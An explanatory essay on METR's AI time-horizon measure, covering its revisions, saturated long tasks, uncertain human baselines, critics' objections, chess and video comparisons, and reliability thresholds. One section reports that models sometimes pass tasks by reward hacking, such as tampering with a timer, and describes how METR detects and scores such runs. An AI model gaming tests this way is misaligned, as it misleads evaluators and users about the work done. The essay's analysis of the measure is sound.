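The two figures for the whole period since 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest the earliest models and used their old values for both. The choice of row matters because, over two years, growing 17-fold a year gives an increase of about 300-fold, while growing 3.6-fold a year gives about 13-fold. The bottom row is the least certain because it depends on the fewest models, and the newest of those have the widest intervals.

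METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, with an estimate of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Penalising the slope makes the curve flatter, and if a model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours, so this statistical choice had apparently added more than two hours.

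METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, with the horizon of "at least 16 hours" that Anthropic later cited. On the same day, METR added a notice to the page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The tasks METR had at the time could not have distinguished a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

METR published results from a new suite of tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The Information reported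 that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). It also reported that the length of tasks these models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months each, although the two estimates come from different suites. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days that METR reported in January, so the November figure is not evidence of a new acceleration. Both press reports say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which could give the impression of a small acceleration. The original doubling time was seven months, and the faster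 estimates came from looking only at models released since 2023.

### Running out of long tasks

The upper end of the scale has always depended on very few tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the enlarged suite of 228 tasks was nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

Scores on most saturated benchmarks bunch together just below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's measurements instead develop an extremely wide confidence interval. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to estimate it. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but set almost no upper limit on it.

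Suppose one model has a horizon of 16 hours, another has a horizon of 32 hours, and *β* is 1 for both. The formula gives them success rates of 67% and 80% on eight-hour tasks. If all 31 of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 took eight hours, the first model would pass about 21 and the second about 25. The second model's horizon is twice as long, but a difference of four tasks can easily come from luck, for instance if the suite happens to include a few subjects on which one model performs well.

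The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at the rates METR measured in January. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. With intervals this wide, it is very hard to tell whether a new model that seems to leap ahead of the trend, as Opus 4.6 did, has really done so.

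Running the same tasks more often would not help much. METR now gives each model six runs per task, but on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run, so a seventh would probably have had the same result. Enlarging the suite did help. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the first version to 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1.

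Adding longer tasks is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. If half the attempts failed, as they did in the original study, each successful one would cost about $16,000, and METR would want several for every task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would spend a month on such a task, since they might have to leave their jobs.

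### Long tasks that nobody has timed

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and had estimated the other 26. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The description of the November suite suggests that it also relies on estimates for its longest tasks, which is understandable because measuring them would be expensive.

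METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the human times. To calculate the intervals, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and measures how much the results vary. This shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. But every sample uses the same human times, so if a task listed as eight hours would really take most experts 20, the intervals won't reflect that error.

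*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as expected if the people who failed needed more time than those who succeeded. The largest effect came from assuming that all the human times were wrong in the same direction. If they were off by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind a measured 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

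The choice of baseliners could cause such an error. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people similar to its own staff. Most baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical programmers. If they are faster than most, their times and the resulting horizons are too short. METR thinks the horizons are more likely to be too long overall. Its baseliners start without knowing the code or the project, while professionals usually know both well, so the recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

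### Runs that pass by cheating

As on RE-Bench, an AI system can sometimes pass a task by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it by hand, with keyword searches and with language models, and several people review suspicious runs before deciding how to score them. Some of the tasks METR changed or removed in January 2026 had been too easy to cheat on.

Even when reviewers are sure a model cheated, it isn't obvious how to count the run. Suppose a model passes seven out of ten tasks of a certain length, but cheats on three of the seven. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR leaves those tasks out. The model's horizon could be above or below that length depending on how METR counts the cheating.

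Counting these runs as failures makes sense for measuring how much useful work the model will do, because a company that asked for a faster program can't use one that only tampers with the timer. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been available. The suite has so few long tasks that decisions about a handful of runs could move a leading model's time horizon by several hours.

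The software around the model matters less, at least on average. When METR tested models on the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old software and 164 minutes with its new software. But Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the new software, and METR found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better with the old software.

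### How firm the trend is

METR responds to doubts about its figures mainly by arguing that the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the comparison between models is much less affected.

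The algebra is simple if the error is the same at every length. Suppose that all the horizons are too long by a factor *c*. The measured horizon after *m* months is then *c* × H(*m*), and its logarithm is

log₂ *c* + log₂ H(0) + *m*/*D*.

The error moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope, 1/*D*, so the doubling time *D* stays the same. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even those where the horizons more than doubled.

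METR's argument is weaker if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler notes that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, and the available data can't rule this out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but only half of what they should be for eight-hour ones. Progress from one-minute to eight-hour tasks would then be 9.9 doublings instead of the measured 8.9, so the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks are too high, the true doubling time is longer.

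Kwa and colleagues may have seen this effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the difference may come from the estimates of human time, which assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates may be too short, particularly for the easier problems. That would make the horizons of older, weaker models look shorter than they were, and the growth since then look faster.

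METR's January revision is another reason for some caution. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A change of that size doesn't threaten the conclusion that horizons have grown exponentially and quickly, but it means that a difference like that between 3.6 and 4.3 months is too small to show that progress has sped up.

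*How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the time horizon adds anything to an ordinary test score. It finds that a model's overall accuracy, the share of all tasks it passes, is enough to reproduce METR's trend almost exactly.

A steady rise in accuracy can correspond to a steady doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings in length, from one minute to 1,024 minutes, and every model's success rate falls off equally sharply as tasks get longer. A model with a 16-minute horizon then passes about 40% of the tasks, a model with a 32-minute horizon about 50%, and a model with a 64-minute horizon about 60%. Each doubling of the horizon adds ten percentage points, so if accuracy rises by ten points every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. A chart of accuracy on a linear scale then has the same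 shape as a chart of the horizon on a logarithmic scale.

The labels are still useful because a horizon of about an hour, unlike a raw score, can be compared across suites and with a job that someone wants done. Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for AI because they require it to stay coherent for a long time. Given the critique, however, a rising horizon doesn't prove that models are getting better at this. A steady rise in accuracy would produce the same trend even if the models had mainly become more knowledgeable or better at programming.

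## When similar task times hide different abilities

A rising time horizon doesn't show which abilities have improved. Critics of time-based measures attribute this to the fact that tasks that take people equally long can require different abilities. Two systems with the same horizon may therefore share few abilities.

### Information theory and the Northwest Passage

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (Adam Scholl, 2025) compares how long two achievements took. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of communication. Roald Amundsen took about three years to get through the Northwest Passage, the Arctic sea route between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Scholl asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three fifths as hard. It is hard to see what that would mean, because Shannon needed new concepts while Amundsen needed seamanship and endurance,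 and neither man's talent would have helped the other much.

Tasks can be hard for many other reasons. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous energy, factoring the first trillion digits of π takes an enormous amount of computation, and convincing Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would take extraordinary persuasion. Scholl accepts that longer tasks are usually harder, all else being equal, but he thinks tasks rarely differ only in length.

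A reader replied that digging and factoring take so long because they repeat the same simple steps, which makes them unlike scientific work. Persuading Putin is a better comparison, because you would have to try an approach, learn from its failure and adjust the next one while keeping the goal in mind. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", meaning work in which one step has to follow another. This separates digging from scientific work, but it doesn't separate Shannon's work from Amundsen's, because both men spent years on decisions that depended on earlier ones.

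Scholl also suggests checking whether a measure of AI ability helps describe differences between people. He can't think of a sense in which Isaac Newton's or James Watt's mind had an exceptional "time horizon". Another reader objected that AI systems may have different limits from ours. Working memory explains a good deal of the variation in human intelligence, but it might explain almost none among aliens who all had far more of it than they needed. Scholl agreed that AI might need its own measures, but said that nobody knows yet what they are, and that people are still our main evidence about how capable agents work. The reader's point is a good answer to Scholl's check, but it is also a reason to doubt METR's method. If AI systems are so unlike us, the time we need for a task may be a poor guide to how hard they will find it.

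METR could avoid comparing Shannon with Amundsen by measuring different kinds of work separately, so that an AI would have one horizon for scientific problems and another for expeditions. METR's current horizon covers mostly software and doesn't measure performance on expeditions anyway. But Scholl thinks even software engineering is too mixed, since it includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Experiments would be needed to show whether human time tracks difficulty within such a mixed field.

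### Quick answers that took years to learn

Most people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes. People who can solve a simple differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change, may need about as long. Daniel Filan raised this example in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, AXRP. Far fewer people can solve the equation, so it seems harder in some sense, but METR would give both tasks about the same length because it times only the people who succeed.

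David Rein, a researcher at METR, replied that this is what METR wants. Many benchmarks already test problems that few people can solve, and models do well on them. Models can answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions but fail at errands anyone could run. Rein wants to leave expertise out of the measure and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he calls that idea "mushy". METR's tasks don't leave expertise out completely. One task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for making short fingerprints of files. Rein says this depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

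Steven Byrnes raised a similar objection with Ngo in the discussion below *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. The physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over many years. A chess grandmaster who looked at a board for one second could easily beat GPT-4, then the leading model. These count as one-second tasks only because the measured time excludes the years of learning.

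Byrnes's most detailed example comes from his own work on a new type of lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. He spent a month or two working out how to think about it. After that, if someone suggested a less powerful laser, he could immediately list the advantages and disadvantages and suggest ways around the problems, even if the question had never come up before. Byrnes is interested in the ability he used during that first month or two, when he was forming concepts for a device unlike anything described on the internet. He proposed allowing the human experts only knowledge that appears several times online, so that private study would not give them an advantage in the comparison.

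Ngo answered that the research and the questions are separate tasks. A month of new lidar research is a one-month task, so his framework predicts that it will require a 1-month AGI. Asking only about the device that one expert has just studied is "overfitting", because the questions are chosen to suit that expert. If the questions covered lidar in general, GPT-4 would probably know some things that the expert didn't.

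Byrnes then suggested letting Witten choose the question. Witten could pose a string theory problem that no AI had any hope of answering, and then answer it himself. Ngo replied that an AI could just as well pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated maths problem. But a person might well solve that problem in an hour, whereas Byrnes thought that if GPT-4 couldn't answer Witten's question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years.

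Ngo's reply works for his purpose, because a *t*-AGI has to beat most experts at most tasks, and it doesn't matter much if a few specialists have private knowledge of a few subjects. The reply is less useful for judging whether an AI could replace a particular colleague, because people at work spend much of their time on things they have been studying for months.

Kwa and colleagues measured how much such knowledge can matter. They took five recent issues (bugs and small requests) from one of METR's code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. The maintainers, who knew the code, fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Outside contractors then attempted four of the tasks, and three AI models attempted all six. The maintainers graded every fix from 0 (needs a complete rethink) to 1 (acceptable as is). The table gives both groups' times on the four tasks they shared, and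 the average grade of OpenAI's o1.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.875 |
| Fix one half of an issue that contained two problems | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, for a fix graded 0.25 | 0 |

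The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On the whole, the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

That clarifies which people METR means, but it doesn't remove the objection. The first three tasks in the table have the same maintainer's time and similar contractors' times, yet o1 did well on two of them and failed the third every time. None of the three models managed to add the comments in about 30 attempts. The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one asked what the statistical method was, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Four tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that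 two groups can both find a task slow or hard because they lack different knowledge or skills.

### Good work and work that barely passes

With METR's pass marks, excellent work counts the same as work that barely meets the standard. A pass mark can also exaggerate a small difference in quality.

Suppose the pass mark is 65 and each system's scores across runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A system that averages 60 passes 16% of its runs, one that averages 70 passes 84%, and one that averages 95 passes practically all of them. Raising the average by 10 points, from 60 to 70, adds 68 percentage points to the pass rate, but raising it by another 25 points adds only 16.

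Something like this may have happened on RE-Bench's seven research tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its runs and o3 passed 40%, although their pass rates on the more varied HCAST tasks were much closer, at 58% and 65%. We can't tell from the pass rates alone whether o3 was far better at research or its scores rose moderately and crossed the passing mark.

The obvious remedy is to raise the standard and time people again, so that passable work and excellent work count as two tasks with different human times. Ngo's definition already sets a high standard, since a *t*-AGI has to beat what the experts produce. METR would need new baseliners for each standard, which would be expensive, and reliable judges. Different maintainers' grades of the same fixes to METR's code had correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, while the contractors' grades had correlations of only 0.5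 to 0.6.

Using the scores directly has its own problems. Kwa and colleagues tried this and got a horizon of nearly two hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about double the figure they got with pass marks. They think the higher figure is misleading, because on most tasks it is easier to average half of the available score than to match a human's performance half the time. The method also helps recent models most, since mainly the longer tasks have graded scores.

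### Turning a score into a time

Another way to avoid a pass mark is to measure a system's equivalent human time, which is the time an average expert would need to reach the system's score on the same task. Comparisons such as RE-Bench provide the data for this because they record experts' scores after different amounts of time.

Let H(*t*) be the average score of experts who have worked for time *t*. (H stands for the human score here, not for a time horizon.) If experts keep improving, each score corresponds to one time, so we can read the curve backwards. A system that scores *a* has the equivalent human time

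T = H⁻¹(*a*).

By definition, experts who work for time T reach the score *a*, so H(T) = *a*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *a* gives H′(T) × dT/d*a* = 1, and therefore

dT/d*a* = 1/H′(T).

H′(T) is the rate at which experts are improving at time T. An extra point corresponds to very little time when they are improving quickly, and to a great deal when they have almost stopped.

Suppose experts' scores on a task rise steadily from 20 to 80 between the 50th and the 60th minute, perhaps because that is when most of them find the key idea. Each additional point then takes them ten seconds. The equivalent human time is 50 minutes for an AI that scores 20 and 60 minutes for an AI that scores 80, so two very unequal systems look almost the same by this measure.

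On the second task, experts reach a score of 80 after eight hours and improve steadily to 82 by the 40th hour. Two systems that score 80 and 82 are nearly equal, but their equivalent human times differ fivefold. A one-point error in an AI's score would shift its equivalent human time by 16 hours on this task, compared with ten seconds on the first.

The human task times behind METR's horizon have a related weakness, because each one is the time people need to reach a pass mark. The second invented task would count as an eight-hour task with a pass mark of 80, but as a 40-hour task with a pass mark of 82. A model that reliably scored 85 would pass either way, so raising the mark by two points would make it appear capable of tasks five times as long.

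Sometimes T doesn't exist. If experts' average score levels off at 85, no amount of time corresponds to a score of 90, and we can say only that a system scoring 90 does better than experts do on average, however long they work. This can happen even if many individual experts do well. Suppose half of them solve a puzzle within an hour and score 100, while the other half never solve it and score 0. Their average never rises above 50, so a system that averages 60 has no equivalent human time.

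The best reply to this objection is that scores can be misleading too. The gap between 20 and 80 looks large because we assume that points measure something important, but the test's designer could have awarded them differently. Suppose the designer replaces every score *x* with *g*(*x*), where *g* is any function that keeps the scores in the same order. For a single expert, the human curve becomes *g*(H(*t*)) and the AI's score becomes *g*(*a*). The expert still reaches the AI's score after the same amount of time, so T doesn't change. The same is true if H is the median expert's score, though not always if it is the average. Equivalent human time therefore has an advantage over a raw score, because it doesn't depend on how the designer spaced the points.

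This reply is convincing when the points are arbitrary, but much less so when they count something that matters in itself. If the score is the number of patients out of 100 who get the right diagnosis, a system that scores 20 is far worse than one that scores 80, even though doctors could go from 20 to 80 in ten minutes. For such a task, it would be best to publish both the score and the time.

There is one case in which the conversion doesn't distort anything on a logarithmic scale. If experts gain the same number of points, *b*, every time they double their working time, then

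H(*t*) = *c* + *b* log₂ *t*,

where *c* is a constant. Every *b* points of difference between two systems then corresponds to one doubling of human time, whether the systems are weak or strong. Whether people improve like this at a given task has to be measured.

### What extra time is worth in chess

Chess is a good place to look, because players have ratings on a scale called Elo, which predicts results. A player who is *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

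1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. That is 0.64 with a lead of 100 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which both experts and novices chose better moves when they could think for longer. This shows that more time helps people play better, but not how many rating points they gain from each doubling of thinking time.

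Hobbyists have estimated how many Elo points a chess program gains when its processor time doubles. In the TalkChess forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, JayRod recalls estimates of 60, 72, 75 and 100 points. These figures are informal and may not apply to people, but they show how sensitive an equivalent human time would be to the estimate used.

Suppose people gained *e* points for each doubling, and a program were rated *d* points above a player who thinks for *m* minutes per move. The player would need

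T = *m* × 2^(*d*/*e*)

minutes per move to match the program. Take a program 800 points ahead of someone who thinks for three minutes. If a doubling is worth 100 points, the player needs 8 doublings, or about 13 hours per move. If it is worth 60 points, the player needs 13.3 doublings, or more than 500 hours per move. Both values of *e* are among the estimates JayRod recalls, and they lead to answers that differ by a factor of 40.

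The gain from each doubling probably isn't constant either. A table in *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess thread, lists ratings for chess programs at nine time controls, each twice as long as the last. The first doubling adds 144 points and the eighth adds 51. If people's gains shrink in a similar way, a player who already thinks for a long time would need far more than 13 doublings to catch up, and might never do so.

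Epoch AI reports that Tamay Besiroglu used a calculation of this kind to criticise METR's measure. He found that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. Epoch thinks the figure for modern programs is probably wrong, but points out that nobody has measured how well people play when they have decades. It also calls his assumed relationship between ratings and time speculative.

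Besiroglu's broader point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The programs of the early 1990s could only play chess, so researchers who judged progress by the programs' day-long horizon would have been badly wrong about how close AI was to doing a person's work. Epoch notes that some researchers at the time thought chess was highly relevant to AGI, and it asks whether today's focus on software tasks with clear answers is a similar mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, which tests general-purpose models on a variety of tasks.

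A chess rating also depends on what the player has learned. A beginner who thinks for a day about each move will not play like Byrnes's grandmaster, and may spend most of the day considering bad moves. The time a person would need to match a program therefore depends heavily on the person, and most people may be unable to match it however long they think.

How long people think about a problem depends on more than its difficulty. Russek and colleagues analysed more than 12 million online chess games, using a strong chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on the move chosen by a shallow one in each position. Players thought for longer where a deep search helped more, and stronger players did this more than weaker ones. A player can therefore spend little time on a very difficult position if they see that more thinking won't help. Kwa and colleagues say that METR's payment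 scheme similarly encouraged baseliners to give up on hard tasks and move on to others where they expected to earn more.

### Long tasks that are easy for AI

Some tasks that take people a very long time are easy for AI. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 83% on a test of keeping track of very long artificial conversations.

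Byrnes used reading to argue that one-month tasks can differ enormously. In 2023 he thought that AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, if it couldn't already, but that language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research. He suggested that one reason for the difference is that several readers can divide up a book. Ngo replied that experts would keep writing better summaries than AI for some time, because a good summary also explores how the book's ideas relate to each other. This is a fair reply about summaries, but it doesn't apply to looking up a single fact, where the answer is either right or wrong.

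METR's measure partly avoids this problem by counting only serial work. Many people could split up the search for a fact, so it isn't a long task in METR's sense.

The length of a video is also a bad guide to how long a person needs to answer questions about it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That wouldn't mean the model had a 17-hour horizon, because a person can skip through a video and answer much faster than it plays.

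METR also checked whether long videos seemed easy only because most of the footage was irrelevant. It ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions from a test that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. A question may require the model to combine a few moments, whether the video lasts a minute or an hour.

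This helps explain why time works better as a measure for programming. A longer programming task usually has more steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result, so human time predicts failure. When a task takes longer without having more steps, as in searching a long text, human time is no longer informative.

### How well human time predicts success

The main evidence for measuring AI by task time is that AI models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and fitted a line relating these averages to the logarithm of the time people took. The line accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² ≈ 0.83).

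That relationship is strong, but it is a weaker guide to a particular task than it seems, for two reasons. First, averaging over models smooths out the peculiarities of each one, so human time would be a worse guide to whether a given model will pass than to the models' average performance. Second, the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. Naming a file is predictably easier than a day of research, and such extreme comparisons contribute a great deal to R².

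A rough calculation shows how much the range matters. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over 14 doublings of human time, which is about the distance from two seconds to eight hours. If V is the variation that time accounts for and S is the remaining scatter, then

R² = V / (V + S).

An R² of 0.83 means that V is about 4.9 times S. Tasks between two and eight hours span only two doublings. V is proportional to the square of the range, so for these tasks it shrinks by a factor of 49, to about 0.1 times S. If the scatter stays the same, R² falls to 0.09. Human time could therefore be an excellent guide over the whole suite but almost useless for choosing between a three-hour task and a five-hour one. The 0.09 is only an illustration, because the real tasks aren't spread so evenly and the scatter probably varies with length.

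Kwa and colleagues say that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models". Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess carried a penalty. The researchers also rated tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a situation that changes while the AI is working or a mistake that can't be undone. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. Rein told AXRP that METR is looking for other task properties that would help explain success and failure, but that people disagree about what counts as messy. One of his colleagues considers none of METR's tasks messy, because a program can score them all.

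Different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two models' results. This is some evidence that tasks have a common level of difficulty for AI, which human completion time partly captures. But the models had similar designs and training data, so they may also share weaknesses unrelated to how long a task takes people.

METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if task length predicts failure too weakly, which it defines as doubling the length multiplying the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. Competitive programming problems easily met this standard, but questions about videos did not. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, time seemed to predict the results of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but those of Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. METR found that the relationship weakened as models approached the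 top of the test, so time may stop being a useful predictor as models improve.

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. METR expected a job's price to be a decent guide to the hours it took, and therefore to its difficulty. But price had no significant correlation with whether o1 succeeded, and METR said in its note on the limits of the time horizon that it still didn't know why.

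This is weaker evidence against task time than it first appears. A client may pay more because the job is urgent or because they don't know how long it should take, and nobody timed the freelancers. The result also covers only one model. But these jobs are closer to ordinary paid work than most of METR's tasks are, so it would be worth timing people on a sample of them. If o1's success were also unrelated to the actual hours, the strong correlation on METR's own tasks would look much less general.

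Scholl gives two reasons to expect that it might be less general. To put a task in an automatic benchmark, someone has to know exactly what would count as a solution, and he argues that many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. Developers can also train models directly on tasks that a program can score, so AI is likely to be unusually good at them. METR largely accepts the second point in its note. It says it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance, because this requires more realistic training environments than the AI companies have.

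### Predicting success and defining ability

Much of the disagreement between METR and its critics comes from using human task time in two different ways. One is to predict failure, with the claim that AI will usually fail more often at tasks that take people longer. The other is to define ability, so that any system with a longer time horizon counts as more capable.

The first claim is useful because it can be shown to be false, as it was for questions about videos. The comparison of Shannon with Amundsen does little to refute it, because a predictor can have many exceptions and still be right on average. One of Scholl's readers compared the horizon to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as developers use more data and computing power. Nobody had a basic theory of why those errors should be related to so many practical skills, but they were. Scholl answered that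 the evidence for scaling laws is stronger, and that it is unclear what they imply about when particular abilities will arrive.

Scholl accepts that a measure can predict things without corresponding to any single underlying trait. He mentions Raven's Matrices, a visual pattern-completion test that predicts more about people than one might expect. But he questions how far such predictions extend, and compares using METR's tasks to forecast world-changing AI with using Stone Age canoeing records to forecast when people would reach the moon. The comparison is probably too harsh for forecasts of when AI will do longer software projects, since METR tests similar work, but it is a reasonable warning about abilities such as original science, which METR's tasks barely test.

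Time works much less well as a definition of ability. If horizons were measured on chess, a program from 1992 would count as more capable than GPT-4, which had a horizon of a few minutes on METR's tasks. Two systems with eight-hour horizons would count as equally capable, even if one failed because it lacked knowledge and the other because it lost track of its plan. The first might only need access to a library, while the second might need a different design or training. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the tasks each one failed than from their horizons.

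## How reliability, field and context change the figure

In the first version of METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. On the same tasks, its 80% horizon, the task length at which METR estimates that it succeeds four times out of five, was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who can't easily check the model's work would care more about the 80% horizon, and might want a much stricter standard than that.

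### From 50% to 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so requiring more reliability seemed to delay when AI reaches a given task length without changing how fast the horizon grows. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, the delay is about 14 months.

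METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Setting the chance of success in its formula to 80% gives

*t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*),

so the ratio between the horizons depends only on the slope *β*. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one. The gap for Opus 4.5 is nearly elevenfold, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.58. Its success rate therefore falls off unusually slowly as tasks get longer.

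This can make an improvement look like a weakness. Suppose a new model does as well as the old one on short tasks but solves more of the day-long ones. The curve flattens to fit the new results, and a flatter curve can imply a lower success rate on short tasks. In its January 2026 note, METR warns that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon for this reason. The Decoder took the figures for Opus 4.5 to mean that the model is strong mainly on longer tasks. That may be right, but the curve probably exaggerates the pattern. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but doesn't have enough tasks to fit one.

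People need less reliability when they can easily check the result. METR thinks some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. But a mathematician with software that checks proofs might accept a model that fails nine times out of ten, as long as each attempt costs little.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

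METR's formula can produce a 99% horizon for any model, and for Opus 4.5 it gives about seven seconds. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got less than a minute, but noted that METR's data can't support estimates at such high success rates. Figures like these mostly reflect the shape METR chose for the curve.

METR's note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the original suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would pass all 14 about half the time, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether its true success rate was 95% or 99%. On 300 tasks, a system with a 95% success rate would fail about 15 and one with a 99% rate about 3, a difference researchers could detect.

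The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would also have to be varied, since a suite of 300 similar tasks might leave out whatever would make the system fail in real use.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's curve is not the only one that fits its results. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler one. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. If that rate is *λ*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing is

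*p* = e^(−*λt*).

The chance falls to a half when *t* is ln 2/*λ*. This length is the 50% time horizon, *h*, so we can also write

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

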